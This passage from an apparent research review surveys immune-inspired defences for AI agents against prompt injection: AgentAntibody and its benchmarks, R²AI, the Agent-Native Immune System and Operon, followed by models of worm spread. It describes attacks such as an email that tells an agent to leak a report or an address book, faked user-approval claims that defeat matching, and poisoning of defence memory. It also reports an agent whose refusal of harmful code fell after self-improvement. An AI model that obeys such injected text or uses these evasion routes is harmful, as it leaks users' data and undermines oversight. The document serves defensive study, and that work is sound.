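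In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no defence can solve this problem completely. An attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer of information looks legitimate, and stricter rules will block legitimate transfers. As in Downie and colleagues' model of immune thresholds, only better information lets a defender escape this trade-off. AgentAntibody gets that information from the user's reactions to earlier cases.

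### One encounter from start to finish

Weng and colleagues follow the request for the financial report through their system. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, makes the judgements at each step.

1. **Extraction.** The system picks out every passage in the email that could influence the agent, whether or not it looks harmful. It describes each passage by its intent (getting the agent to disclose internal material), its mechanism (presenting the disclosure as a routine request) and its effect on the user's goal (advancing it, while exploiting its silence about who may receive the report). Together these make up the passage's "epitope", the immunologists' word for the part of a molecule that an antibody binds. Names and addresses are kept separate.
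2. **Matching.** A quick search selects the stored antibodies that most resemble the passage. A closer comparison then gives each of them a confidence score.
3. **Response.** If an antibody's score reaches its threshold, the system applies the response stored with it.
4. **Feedback.** The user can mark any action as a successful attack or a false positive.
5. **Update.** The system proposes a change to the library and checks it before saving it.

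Each antibody has an epitope of its own, along with conditions that should hold if it applies and exceptions that rule it out. In the closer comparison, the model scores how well the antibody covers the passage's intent (s_i), mechanism (s_m) and effect on the goal (s_g), each from 0 to 1. The confidence is

C = G × (s_i + s_m + s_g) / 3.

G is 0 if any exception applies. Otherwise it is the share of the antibody's conditions that hold, or 1 if it has none.

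In the example, the library already contains an antibody from an earlier leak. Its two conditions are that non-public material would leave its trusted circle and that the user has not authorised this. Both hold, so G is 1. The three scores are 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00, which gives a confidence of 0.92, above the antibody's threshold of 0.75. If only one condition had held, the confidence would have been 0.46 and the antibody would not have matched. If the user had approved the disclosure, an exception would have reduced the confidence to zero.

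The response forbids the agent to send the report to that one address until the user agrees. The agent still finds the report, then asks the user whether to share it. It can still use email for everything else. As with the delays in pH, a mistaken match does limited damage, because the user has to answer a question but the task doesn't fail.

### What the system learns from

When an attack succeeds and no antibody matched it, the system creates one from the passage's epitope. If an antibody matched but failed to stop the attack, the system first strengthens that antibody's response and may also widen what it recognises. After a false positive, the system usually adds an exception or raises the threshold.

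Often the user will give no feedback. The system then treats its own decision to block something as weak evidence of an attack. In the example, it only records that the antibody has been used once more. If it counted every block as a confirmed attack, it would reinforce its own mistakes, just as RAILS could by storing pictures under the wrong labels.

The validator, which checks each change before it is saved, is another request to the language model. It confirms that the change suits the feedback, so that a false positive can only narrow an antibody. It also removes names, accounts and web addresses from the parts used to recognise attacks. For a new antibody, it tests whether a paraphrase of the attack would still match and replays the missed attack. If any check fails, the library stays unchanged.

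### A benchmark of unstated limits

Most existing benchmarks count an attack as successful when it diverts the agent from the user's stated goal. Weng and colleagues therefore built their own, LatentBoundaryBench, with 200 cases for two agents. The agent that handles documents should ask before sending non-public material outside the organisation or giving project material to someone who isn't on the project. The agent that makes payments should ask before paying someone new or paying a known recipient an unusually large amount.

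Each of the 160 attack cases pairs a legitimate request with one that crosses a limit. Both requests fit the user's goal and need the same tool, so a defence can't succeed by disabling it. The other 40 cases contain only permitted requests. The agent can look up trusted facts, such as whether it has paid someone before, but not the rule that makes those facts matter.

Two people wrote the cases, using AI assistants to vary the wording, and two others independently checked all 200. The checkers rejected ten cases in total, and the writers replaced them. This is careful work for a new benchmark, but the benchmark tests only four rules.

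With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and no defence, 99.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Three of the four rival defences hardly changed this. The fourth, MELON, runs a task again with the user's request masked and compares the agent's actions in the two runs. It reduced the attack success rate to 3.8 per cent, but the agent then completed only 3.5 per cent of the legitimate tasks. Starting from an empty library, AgentAntibody let through 2.5 per cent of the attacks, and the agent completed 99.0 per cent of the tasks.

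Each agent faced 80 attacks, so 2.5 per cent is two successful attacks, one for each limit that the agent had to learn. That is about the best a system that learns from its misses can do. But the agent had only two simple rules to learn, and the rival defences received no feedback to learn them from. The comparison also does not show whether a user could do just as well by adding the rule to the agent's standing instructions after the first mistake.

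### Learning from an empty library

Weng and colleagues also used AgentDyn and AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking. The three benchmarks included nine agents with different jobs, and each agent faced a series of 80 attacks mixed with harmless tasks. The researchers repeated the tests with four inexpensive language models running the agents. Each agent had its own library and received at most ten labels for successful attacks and ten for false positives. The system learned from an attack only after the researchers had scored it.

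Averaged over the three benchmarks, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0 per cent after five attacks to 6.1 per cent after 80. That is about 1.75 successes in the first five attacks and 3.1 in the next 75, a rate of about 4.2 per cent for those later attacks. The libraries ended with an average of only 2.44 antibodies. Weng and colleagues don't state which agent model produced these figures, but the final ones nearly match their results for GPT-4o-mini.

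They removed one part of the system at a time to find out which were responsible. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed while under attack, both in per cent.

| Version | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | LatentBoundaryBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.8 / 57.5 | 11.7 / 42.8 | 2.5 / 99.0 |
| Stores the exact text of attacks instead of epitopes | 10.4 / 51.6 | 27.5 / 45.3 | 100.0 / 99.5 |
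| Abandons the whole task after a match | 2.8 / 13.8 | 7.5 / 12.3 | 2.5 / 21.0 |
| Creates antibodies but never refines them | 6.1 / 54.2 | 18.7 / 41.1 | 5.6 / 99.0 |

The targeted responses mainly keep the agent useful. Without them, the agent was slightly safer on two benchmarks but completed less than a third as many tasks on all three. Refining the antibodies helped on every benchmark, and most on AgentDyn.

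Storing exact text failed completely on LatentBoundaryBench, where the wording varies from case to case. The text patterns that Peng and colleagues tested against jailbreaks had a similar weakness.

Memory of exact text did surprisingly well on the other two benchmarks. Without any defence, 46.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 58.8 per cent on AgentDyn. Exact-text memory alone achieved about 85 per cent of the full system's reduction in successful attacks on AgentDojo and two-thirds of it on AgentDyn. This is probably because the attacks repeat. According to AutoDojo's count, each part of AgentDyn combines only nine or ten injection tasks with 20 user tasks, so a series of 80 attacks uses each injection task about eight or nine times. Much of the learning curve may therefore reflect attacks that the system had already met in a different setting, which makes it weaker evidence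 of how the system would handle new ones.

### What a vaccine adds and what it costs

With an empty library, AgentAntibody can't recognise any attacks, so at first only the agent model's own resistance protects the user. To provide some initial protection, Weng and colleagues recruited three people who used AI agents for more than 20 hours a week and had not seen the attacks. Each person used common security knowledge to write three antibodies for every agent, so each vaccinated library started with nine.

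After 80 attacks, 2.0 per cent had succeeded against the vaccinated version, or about 1.6 attacks compared with 4.9 for the other version. Both versions kept learning in the same way, so the rates over the last 50 attacks help to show whether the vaccine made a lasting difference. The table gives the results for AgentDyn, the hardest of the three benchmarks, in per cent. "Harmless tasks" are those completed when there was no attack.

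| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Empty library: all 80 attacks | Empty library: last 50 | Vaccine: all 80 attacks | Vaccine: last 50 | Harmless tasks, empty library | Harmless tasks, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 53.3 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 42.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 75.0 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
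| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 64.4 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the two versions end at the same rate, so the vaccine helped only during the first 30 attacks. The vaccinated version shows no sign of improving with experience, since its rate over the last 50 attacks is slightly higher than its overall rate. With Gemini, the vaccine still helped late in the series. About 15 attacks per series succeeded against the initially empty library, but the system could receive only ten labels, so it probably ran out of feedback before it had finished learning.

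Across all three benchmarks and four models, the vaccine prevented an average of about three successful attacks out of every 80, and about 2.5 of those were among the first 30. It therefore helps mainly during the exposure window, with a small benefit afterwards. The researchers did not test a vaccinated library with learning switched off, so it isn't clear how much the learning added to the vaccine.

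AgentAntibody made agents less useful on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3 to 42.5 per cent. That is only about five tasks out of 45, but the share fell with all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other two benchmarks showed no such general loss. AgentDyn's tasks often depend on helpful instructions from third parties, and antibodies written from general security knowledge probably mistake some of these for attacks.

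Such a loss can easily outweigh the benefit when attacks are rare. If one task in 100 contains an attack and the GPT-4o-mini results hold, the vaccine would prevent six or seven of the first 30 attacks from succeeding, but the agent would also fail at about 320 more harmless tasks. Labels for false positives might reduce these extra failures over time. The vaccine would still be worth using on an agent that can empty a bank account, though probably not on one that sorts newsletters.

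Weng and colleagues' overall score does not reflect this drawback because it leaves out tasks run without an attack. It is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks stopped and the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack. The two versions score almost the same, 81.1 per cent with an empty library and 81.4 per cent with the vaccine. The strongest rival defence scores 36.6 per cent, but it is a weak baseline, since an agent with no defence would score about 43 per cent by the same formula. The rivals score so low because most of them gain security by preventing the agent from doing its job.

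### A judge in place of the user

The "user" in these experiments was the benchmark's scoring program, which made no mistakes in recognising successful attacks and gave feedback before the next attack arrived. As in the "Rapid Response" benchmark, the learning curve therefore measures learning by the number of examples rather than by hours. A real user may find out days later that an agent has sent a report to the wrong person, or never find out. If ten attacks on LatentBoundaryBench arrived before a user first checked the agent's actions, nearly all ten would succeed against an empty library with GPT-4o-mini, compared with about two of 80 in the experiment.

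An automatic judge could shorten that delay. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read the full record of each task after the agent finishes. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, the system writes general rules to prevent it and adds the relevant ones to the agent's instructions for later tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and no rules at the start, this cut the attack success rate from 49.0 to 0.42 per cent on AgentDojo and from 33.04 to 0.54 per cent on AgentDyn.

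These figures are not comparable with AgentAntibody's, though they look better. With the same model and no defence, Weng and colleagues measured success rates of only 17.2 and 4.6 per cent on the two benchmarks, so the attacks or the settings must have differed.

The judge also makes mistakes that a user would not. Some harmless tasks include steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled some of these tasks harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate work. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent scored 66.9 per cent without the rules, 64.7 per cent with a fixed set and 63.1 per cent when the system kept adding to them. A judge that reads only the record of a task can't discover a limit that the user never mentioned. The judge could catch obvious harm quickly, while the user corrects the judge where personal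 limits matter.

Continuous learning did help under attack. Le and colleagues had an automated attacker repeatedly revise its jailbreaks against an agent running on another model, GLM-5.2. The attacker's cumulative success rate was 23.4 per cent without a defence, 13.4 per cent with rules frozen after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4 per cent when the system kept learning.

### Attacks on the defence itself

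In Le and colleagues' tests, the attackers who revised their attacks used only jailbreaks, so the results don't show how well the system would resist prompt injections designed to evade it. Weng and colleagues tested no defence-aware attacks. They fixed the attacks and their order in advance and used the same series for every defence. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that defences for agents have repeatedly failed against attacks their designers hadn't anticipated, and Croce and colleagues found the same with image classifiers.

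An attacker might exploit the confidence formula by using an unfamiliar mechanism. In the financial report example, a message with the same intent and effect on the goal but an entirely unfamiliar mechanism would score 0.67, just below the threshold. An attacker might also try to trigger one of the exceptions, such as by claiming that the user has already approved the request. If the language model doing the matching treated this claim as true, the confidence would drop from 0.92 to zero. Trusted records, like those in LatentBoundaryBench, would make a false claim easier to detect, but an agent may not have them for every decision.

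Asking the user has risks too. *ASPI* (2026) tested ten leading models on 728 scenarios and found that agents were substantially more vulnerable to prompt injection while asking for clarification of a task. Part of the effect came from the channel that carried the answer. AgentAntibody's questions are therefore safest if the reply comes through a channel that only the user can write to.

An attacker could also target the memory. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores false information in one session and relies on it when preparing a payment in a later one. A corrupted antibody could do similar lasting harm by blocking work the user wants or by containing an exception that lets attacks through.

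Weng and colleagues address this danger with the validator, which removes specific names and wording to make it harder for an attacker to plant text in the library. But they report no attempt to poison the library and no test without the validator, so the validator's value is unmeasured. GRAD also uses "antibodies" but learns them from labelled examples. It assumes the labels are trustworthy, so it doesn't address poisoning.

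Honest labels may not be enough to protect a defence that learns, as Huang and colleagues' poisoned updates to jailbreak filters showed. An attacker could send AgentAntibody's user a series of harmless requests that closely resemble a planned attack. Each time the system blocked one, the user would rightly report a false positive, and the system would add an exception or raise the threshold. The validator would probably approve these changes, because a false positive is supposed to narrow an antibody. Testing each change against earlier confirmed attacks might reveal the problem, but the validator replays only the event that prompted the change.

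## Proposals for complete immune systems for AI

AgentAntibody copies one part of the immune system, the library of remembered attacks, and Weng and colleagues could measure how well it learned. Three other papers propose much more complete systems, with counterparts for barriers, fast responses, learning, memory and recovery. The first two report no experiments, and the third tests far less than it specifies, mainly in simulations.

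### R²AI: fast and slow safe models

In *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that AI is becoming more capable much faster than it is becoming safer. Their position paper, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, calls for AI that can both resist known threats and recover from unforeseen ones, properties they call resistance and resilience. Developers usually add safeguards to a finished model and patch them after a failure, but Sun and colleagues want safeguards that keep learning for as long as the system is in use, a principle they call safe-by-coevolution.

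Their design has three parts that developers would build:

- The fast safe model is a lightweight filter made of fixed rules and detectors for particular threats. It screens whatever enters or leaves the system and passes doubtful cases on.
- The slow safe model is a leading general-purpose model that writes the answers and reasons about safety as it does so. It learns gradually and keeps the lessons of past failures.
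- The safety wind tunnel is a simulated testing ground. An attacker program tries to defeat either model or both, and a verifier judges whether the response broke the safety rules. Both models then train on the results.

The outside world supplies the rest. When users find new attacks, developers use them to train the simulated attacker.

Sun and colleagues base their fast–slow division on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between quick intuition and deliberate reasoning, and it doesn't match innate and adaptive immunity very well. The slow model works on the same request as the fast one, so it is slow partly because it reasons for longer. Developers would also update the fast model most often. In effect, it combines an innate layer with a quickly retrained filter like the one Peng and colleagues tested on jailbreaks.

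Over time, the fast model is supposed to learn quick checks from judgements that the slow model reaches by reasoning. For example, if the slow model repeatedly detected strangers inventing emergencies to obtain private data, the fast model would learn to flag such messages immediately. This would save computation and lower the early success rate of similar attacks. But Sun and colleagues give no training procedure for the transfer, and the fast model could also learn the slow model's mistakes.

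### The induction argument

Sun and colleagues offer a short proof that a system built this way could stay safe indefinitely. Let A_t be the system after t updates, and let M be the "safety margin", the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. They make two assumptions:

1. At some point t₀, developers can build a system that is verifiably safe, so A_t₀ ∈ M.
2. An update procedure C exists that always turns a safe system into another safe system. If A_t ∈ M, then A_{t+1} = C(A_t) ∈ M.

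By induction, A_t ∈ M for every t ≥ t₀. The logic is valid, but nearly all the difficulty lies in satisfying the second assumption. The procedure has to preserve safety at every update, even as the system becomes more capable. Developers also need a verifier that can recognise every departure from M, and M has to capture what safety requires.

Small failure rates add up quickly. If each update has a 99 per cent chance of preserving safety, and the updates are independent, a system updated weekly has only about a 35 per cent chance of getting through two years without a failure. At 99.9 per cent per update, the chance is about 90 per cent.

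The proof also doesn't cover what happens between updates. Suppose a system passes its checks on Monday and a new kind of attack succeeds on Wednesday. If M covers only known threats, the system still counts as safe while it does harm. If M covers every possible threat, the attack could not have succeeded, but then the first assumption requires developers to verify a system against attacks that nobody has thought of. The exposure window falls between one step of the induction and the next, and the formula has no term for its length.

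Sun and colleagues accept that threats will sometimes exceed the safeguards. They propose reset-and-recover, in which the system halts and developers diagnose the failure using trusted earlier versions, then redefine M and build a new verified starting point. This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the proof. If resets are unavoidable, the second assumption is false as stated, and the proof covers only the period from each restart to the next unforeseen threat. An earlier version may also be vulnerable to the same attack, since it was checked before anyone knew about the attack.

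The closest evidence on the second assumption comes from agents that improve themselves through practice. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that spent three rounds solving software problems and saved strategies for later use. Nobody attacked its memory. Before this practice, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies added to its instructions, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

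Shao and colleagues also let two small language models train themselves for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one could easily miss this, so M would have to be a fixed standard.

These systems were learning to do their tasks better and had no procedure for preserving safety, so the results don't show that such a procedure is impossible. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents, also objects that a before-and-after comparison doesn't establish that learning caused the failures. A fall of 45 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the longer instructions might account for some of it. The experiments do show that we can't assume safety will survive an update just because nobody meant to weaken it.

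### The Agent-Native Immune System

In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence outside an agent can't detect when an attacker has corrupted the agent's memory or redirected its reasoning. They propose building a six-layer defence into the agent itself.

| Layer | Counterpart in the body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| L0, hardware trust root | DNA integrity and repair | Prove the agent's identity and show that nobody has replaced its software |
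| L1, barrier immunity | Skin and linings | Clean inputs and isolate risky operations before the agent reasons about them |
| L2, innate defence | Macrophages, complement | Apply fixed rules and look for known attacks |
| L3, adaptive defence | T and B cells | Create new defences after an attack |
| L4, ecological governance | Surveillance between cells | Check messages and trust between agents |
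| L5, collective immunity | Memory cells, vaccination | Share defences with other agents |

Shen and colleagues call any defence against a particular attack a vaccine, including one that an agent develops only after suffering that attack.

Some of these vaccines are rules, and others change the model's internal workings. One example of the second kind is a steering vector, s, which developers make by taking the difference between the numbers inside a model when it processes harmful prompts and when it processes harmless ones. The system then adds a multiple of s to the model's internal state h, giving h + αs, to push the model away from harmful reasoning. Another method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it might train about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

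An agent would produce a vaccine as follows:

1. It audits its own reasoning, memory use and actions, and looks for a pattern of security failures.
2. It proposes several small changes to its defences.
3. A "Thymus Simulator" tries each change on a collection of harmless behaviour. It rejects any change that blocks too much of this behaviour, with a limit that is typically between 1 and 5 per cent, or that makes the agent's reasoning less consistent with its goal. This resembles negative selection in early computer immune systems.
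4. The agent puts the accepted changes into its defensive code and then trains them into a LoRA addition.
5. It stores the addition, sends it to other agents and monitors how well it works.

The order of these steps is a weakness. The published algorithm tests the proposed change in the simulator, but then sends other agents a LoRA addition trained from that change, which might behave differently. It also sends the addition before monitoring begins. Elsewhere, Shen and colleagues describe tests against simulated attacks before deployment, which would catch some faulty vaccines, but the algorithm doesn't require a test of the LoRA addition itself.

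The limit on false positives is also hard to meet, because Shen and colleagues apply it to the combined rate of all the vaccines. Twenty vaccines that each wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless actions, independently of one another, would together block about 18 per cent. If the limit were 1 per cent, each could wrongly block only about 0.05 per cent. A tester would need about 6,000 harmless examples without a single false positive to be 95 per cent confident that a vaccine's rate was that low.

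Each shared vaccine carries an expiry time, so that old defences don't accumulate, and a signature tied to the sender's hardware. The signature proves where a vaccine came from but not that it is any good. An agent with genuine software but a poisoned memory could sign a harmful vaccine. Poisoned updates to jailbreak filters pose a similar danger.

Shen and colleagues report no experiments. They say that validation is under way and that they haven't yet run large-scale tests of false positives, response time or the time attackers need to evade a vaccine. They give equations for how attacks and vaccines spread through a group of agents, but report no simulation. In these equations, agents whose protection lapses vanish from the group instead of becoming vulnerable again, so the equations need correcting before anyone uses them.

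### Biological Motifs for Agentic Control

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) borrows from many parts of biology, including gene regulation and cell metabolism, and provides working software called Operon. Its innate layer uses quick pattern filters to look for familiar signs of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Other filters reject input in the wrong format.

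When a filter detects an attack, the system enters a state that Banu calls inflammation. It alerts the people or programs monitoring it, adds checks, keeps more detailed records and temporarily limits what the agent can do. Like the delays in pH, this gives up some speed for security without shutting everything down. It might also share a weakness of pH, since an attacker could send obvious fake attacks to keep the system slow.

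The adaptive part controls access according to trust. The software labels each message by the channel it came through: the user, a tool, a retrieved document or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Each action requires a minimum level of trust. Banu proves that an attacker can't raise a message's trust level by rewording it, provided the labels depend only on the channel and the attacker can't change the channel. For example, a web page that claims to be the system administrator is still labelled as a web page.

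The proof is almost immediate, because rewriting a message doesn't change how it arrived. Banu describes the theorem as intentionally narrow. A low-trust message can't authorise a protected action, but it can still confuse the agent or distort its answer.

Although Banu calls this access control adaptive, it doesn't learn from attacks. It copies the immune system's distinction between the body's own material and foreign material. The developer sets its rules in advance, so it works as an innate layer. Operon does learn an agent's normal behaviour, including its response times and vocabulary. It flags an agent only if the agent behaves abnormally and there is a second sign of trouble, such as a failed test or a repeated anomaly. This imitates the two signals that T cells need.

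Another of Banu's theorems applies to any defence in which one component checks another. Suppose the first component makes an error with probability p, and the checker misses such errors with probability q. If ρ measures how strongly the two failures are correlated, the probability that an error gets through is

pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

If a system and its checker each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 per cent of cases, so the checker prevents nine-tenths of the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 5.5 per cent of cases, and the checker prevents less than half of the errors. Banu cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately from one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. R²AI could have the same problem if developers based its fast and slow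 models on the same underlying model.

Operon's behavioural monitor was tested in simulations in which no language model was under attack. In one simulation, repeated 100 times, it caught every compromised agent and raised false alarms in 0.4 per cent of cases. In another version, with attacks based on AgentDojo, it again caught every compromised agent, with no false alarms. The program represented a compromised agent by altering its behavioural statistics and inserting abnormal values, which are what the monitor is designed to detect. Elsewhere in the paper, Banu reports that injection detection raises few false alarms but misses many attacks.

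A companion paper, *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026), compares several of Operon's mechanisms with simpler ones. It simulates groups of agents that report how strongly they suspect an attack. One method, based on how bacteria sense their numbers, adds up the reports, lets old ones fade and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With 40 per cent of the agents compromised, it detected the problem 71 to 87 per cent of the time and raised no false alarms. A majority vote detected almost nothing. When any single agent could raise the alarm, the group caught nearly every attack but raised false alarms 5 to 18 per cent of the time.

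The majority vote was bound to fail here because the compromised agents, whose reports signalled the attack, were in the minority. A fairer comparison would use the average of the same reports. In the simulation, healthy agents typically reported a suspicion of about 0.15 and compromised ones about 0.8. The average would be about 0.42 in a group of ten with four compromised agents, and 0.16 in a healthy group. A rough calculation suggests that a threshold halfway between these averages would classify over 99 per cent of cases correctly without using bacteria.

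### One injected instruction in all three designs

In the earlier example, an email tells an agent to forward the user's address book to a stranger. Suppose the instruction is politely worded and the user has asked only for a summary. None of the papers reports testing this case, but their designs suggest the following responses.

| Design | First to act | If the sentence gets through | What the system could learn |
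|---|---|---|---|
| R²AI | Fast safe model screens the email | Slow safe model considers it while preparing the summary, and the fast model checks the output | A new rule or retrained detector, followed by a broader lesson in the slow model |
| Agent-Native Immune System | L1 cleans the email and restricts risky operations | L2 applies its rules, and L3 checks the use of tools | A vaccine for this agent, then for others |
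| Biological Motifs | Pattern filters search for known phrases | The trust check refuses to forward the address book without approval | Nothing in the trust check, though developers could add a pattern |

The sentence contains no familiar attack phrase, so the pattern filters would probably miss it. R²AI's first defence would work only if a detector recognised the sentence as suspicious. By contrast, limits on access can stop an attack that nobody recognises. If L1 gives an agent no access to the address book while it summarises email, the agent can't use the address book, however the sentence is worded.

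Banu's trust check could offer similar protection, but only if the email is labelled as retrieved text, which Banu's software treats as untrusted. Agents usually fetch email with a tool, and Banu's default setting gives tools the highest level of trust. If a developer labelled the email by the tool that fetched it, the stranger's sentence would receive that same level of trust. The theorem would then offer no protection, because the attacker wouldn't need to forge anything.

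These systems can learn from an attack only after a person or a program notices it. R²AI relies on automatic detection and user reports, while the Agent-Native Immune System relies heavily on the agent's audit of its own behaviour. Self-auditing is risky against prompt injection because the attack can also mislead the audit. If an email has persuaded the agent that the user wants the address book forwarded, the agent may see nothing wrong when it reviews what it did.

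### When a failure cannot be undone

Sun and colleagues acknowledge the main difference between biological and artificial immunity. Living systems can tolerate the failure of individuals, but a single catastrophic error by an advanced AI might be irreversible. This is a serious problem for the analogy because evolution improved immune defences partly through the deaths of individuals with poor defences, while the species survived. R²AI has no such population, since Sun and colleagues propose to keep improving one lasting system instead of discarding unsafe versions.

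Speeding up the learned response does little to solve this problem. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts an hour for 48 hours before the response arrives, and each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing irreversible harm. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent. Halving the delay reduces that chance only to about 91 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent over the full 48 hours, the innate layer would have to hold the success rate to about one in 480,000 attempts.

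R²AI's best answer is its "wind tunnel", a simulation where the system can fail without hurting anyone. This is an advantage over biology, because developers can copy an AI system, attack the copy as often as they like and discard it. But the simulated attacker learns about unfamiliar attacks partly from real ones, so a new kind of attack may harm someone before the simulation can include it. Sun and colleagues also want to halt the system when it shows "red-line" behaviour, but they define red lines as irreversible, catastrophic risks that must never be crossed, and a halt helps only if it comes before the harm. Their earlier warnings, called "yellow lines", would be safer triggers, but they mark the point where capability begins to outpace safety and wouldn't necessarily reveal a new attack. Restoring an earlier version of the software also can't recall leaked data or undo physical damage.

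Banu's design includes a more direct safeguard, which prevents an agent from authorising an irreversible action through its own reasoning. The action needs a trusted tool result or explicit approval from the user. This takes time and may annoy users, and it works only if developers can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. Many are easy to identify, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Harm that builds up from many small, permitted actions is harder to catch.

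The objection is weaker when a failure is small and people can repair it, as is true of much of what agents do today. Peng and colleagues accepted a similar limit for their rapid response to jailbreaks. The sensible course is to let a defence learn from mistakes that people can correct, and to rely on strict limits set in advance for the rest.

The Agent-Native Immune System protects a whole population of agents, so that one agent's failure can help the others. This does not necessarily avoid the problem, because a population is resilient only if its members differ. Shen and colleagues point out that agents built on the same model can share a steering vector without recalculating it. For the same reason, an attack that defeats one of them will probably work on the others, and it may reach them before the vaccine does.

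## Attacks that spread between AI agents

Sharing a vaccine in time is hard when each compromised agent compromises others. If attackers make attempts at a steady rate, doubling the delay before the response doubles the number that succeed, but if the attack spreads between agents, doubling the delay can multiply the damage hundreds of times. Delay can also make a defence overshoot and oscillate, but the more urgent problem here is how many agents the attack reaches before any response begins.

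### How an infection grows

The simplest description comes from the logistic model, which epidemiologists and biologists use for growth in a limited population. Let N be the number of agents, I the number infected, and r the rate at which one infected agent compromises others while nearly all of them are still healthy. Then

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N).

The part in brackets is the share of agents still healthy. It shrinks as the infection spreads, because infected agents increasingly meet others that already have the infection. Starting from one infected agent, the number after t rounds is

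I(t) = N / [1 + (N − 1)e^(−rt)].

If infections double each round at first, r = ln 2, or about 0.69, and about 2^D agents are infected by the time a response arrives after D rounds. At that rate, the number of infected agents reaches a million (about 2²⁰) in about 20 rounds. The logistic model gives almost exactly the same numbers until a large share of the population is infected.

| Rounds before the response | Infected, simple doubling | Infected, logistic model with a million agents |
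|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,900 |
| 25 | – | 971,100 |
| 30 | – | 999,100 |

Halving the defender's delay from 20 rounds to 10 reduces the number of infected agents about 500-fold. But shortening it from 40 rounds to 30 protects very few agents, because nearly all of them are infected by then.

The number of infected agents a defender faces depends on how many times the infection doubles before the defender responds. If a built-in limit slows the doubling from every round to every two rounds, a response after 20 rounds faces about 1,000 infected agents, the same number as a response after ten rounds without the limit. An innate layer that can't stop an attack can therefore still give the defender more time to develop a specific cure.

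### Slammer and the virus throttle

Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, can leave defenders little time to respond. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a well-known flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected computer sent copies to random internet addresses. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

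According to PBS Frontline's *Cyber War!*, the Slammer worm infected more than 75,000 computers and disrupted cash machines and even an election in Canada. It carried no destructive instructions and did its damage by flooding networks with traffic. Going from one infected computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's speed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* describes human response as ineffective.

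Moore, Shannon and colleagues used simulations in *Internet Quarantine*, another study from 2003, to estimate how quickly a defence would have to act. Their simulated worm was based on Code Red, a much slower worm from 2001, and they tried to keep it to under 1 per cent of vulnerable computers for a day. A filter that recognised the worm's content and blocked it everywhere had to be in place within about two hours. Blocking the addresses of infected computers worked only if each was blocked within about 20 minutes.

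The deadlines differ because one content filter stops every copy of the worm, while address blocking has to block each newly infected computer separately. Address blocking contains the worm only if it cuts off a typical infected computer before that computer infects another. At Slammer's early speed, an infected computer took about 12 seconds on average to find its next victim.

In 2002, Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had proposed a way to slow such worms. A worm tries to contact as many new machines as it can, while an uninfected computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Williamson's virus throttle therefore keeps a short list of recent contacts, typically five, and lets connections to them through at once. It queues all other connections and releases one a second. A long queue suggests infection, so the computer can then stop the program responsible.

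Williamson tested the throttle on records of web browsing and found that it had little effect on normal use. As with pH, which slowed suspicious programs on a single computer, most false positives cause only a short delay. Mail servers and other programs that legitimately contact many machines would need a looser limit.

By a rough calculation, the throttle could have lengthened Slammer's doubling time from 8.5 seconds to about 11 hours. There were 75,000 vulnerable computers among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so about one random attempt in 57,000 reached a vulnerable computer. For the infection to double every 8.5 seconds, each infected computer must have made about 4,700 attempts a second. At one attempt a second, the infection would have taken about a week to reach all 75,000, and people could have written and distributed a filter in that time.

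This assumes that every vulnerable computer had a throttle that covered the kind of message Slammer used. If only half had one, the worm would still have doubled about every 17 seconds among the rest. Such a limit has to be installed almost everywhere to slow an attack much.

### Jailbreaks that pass from agent to agent

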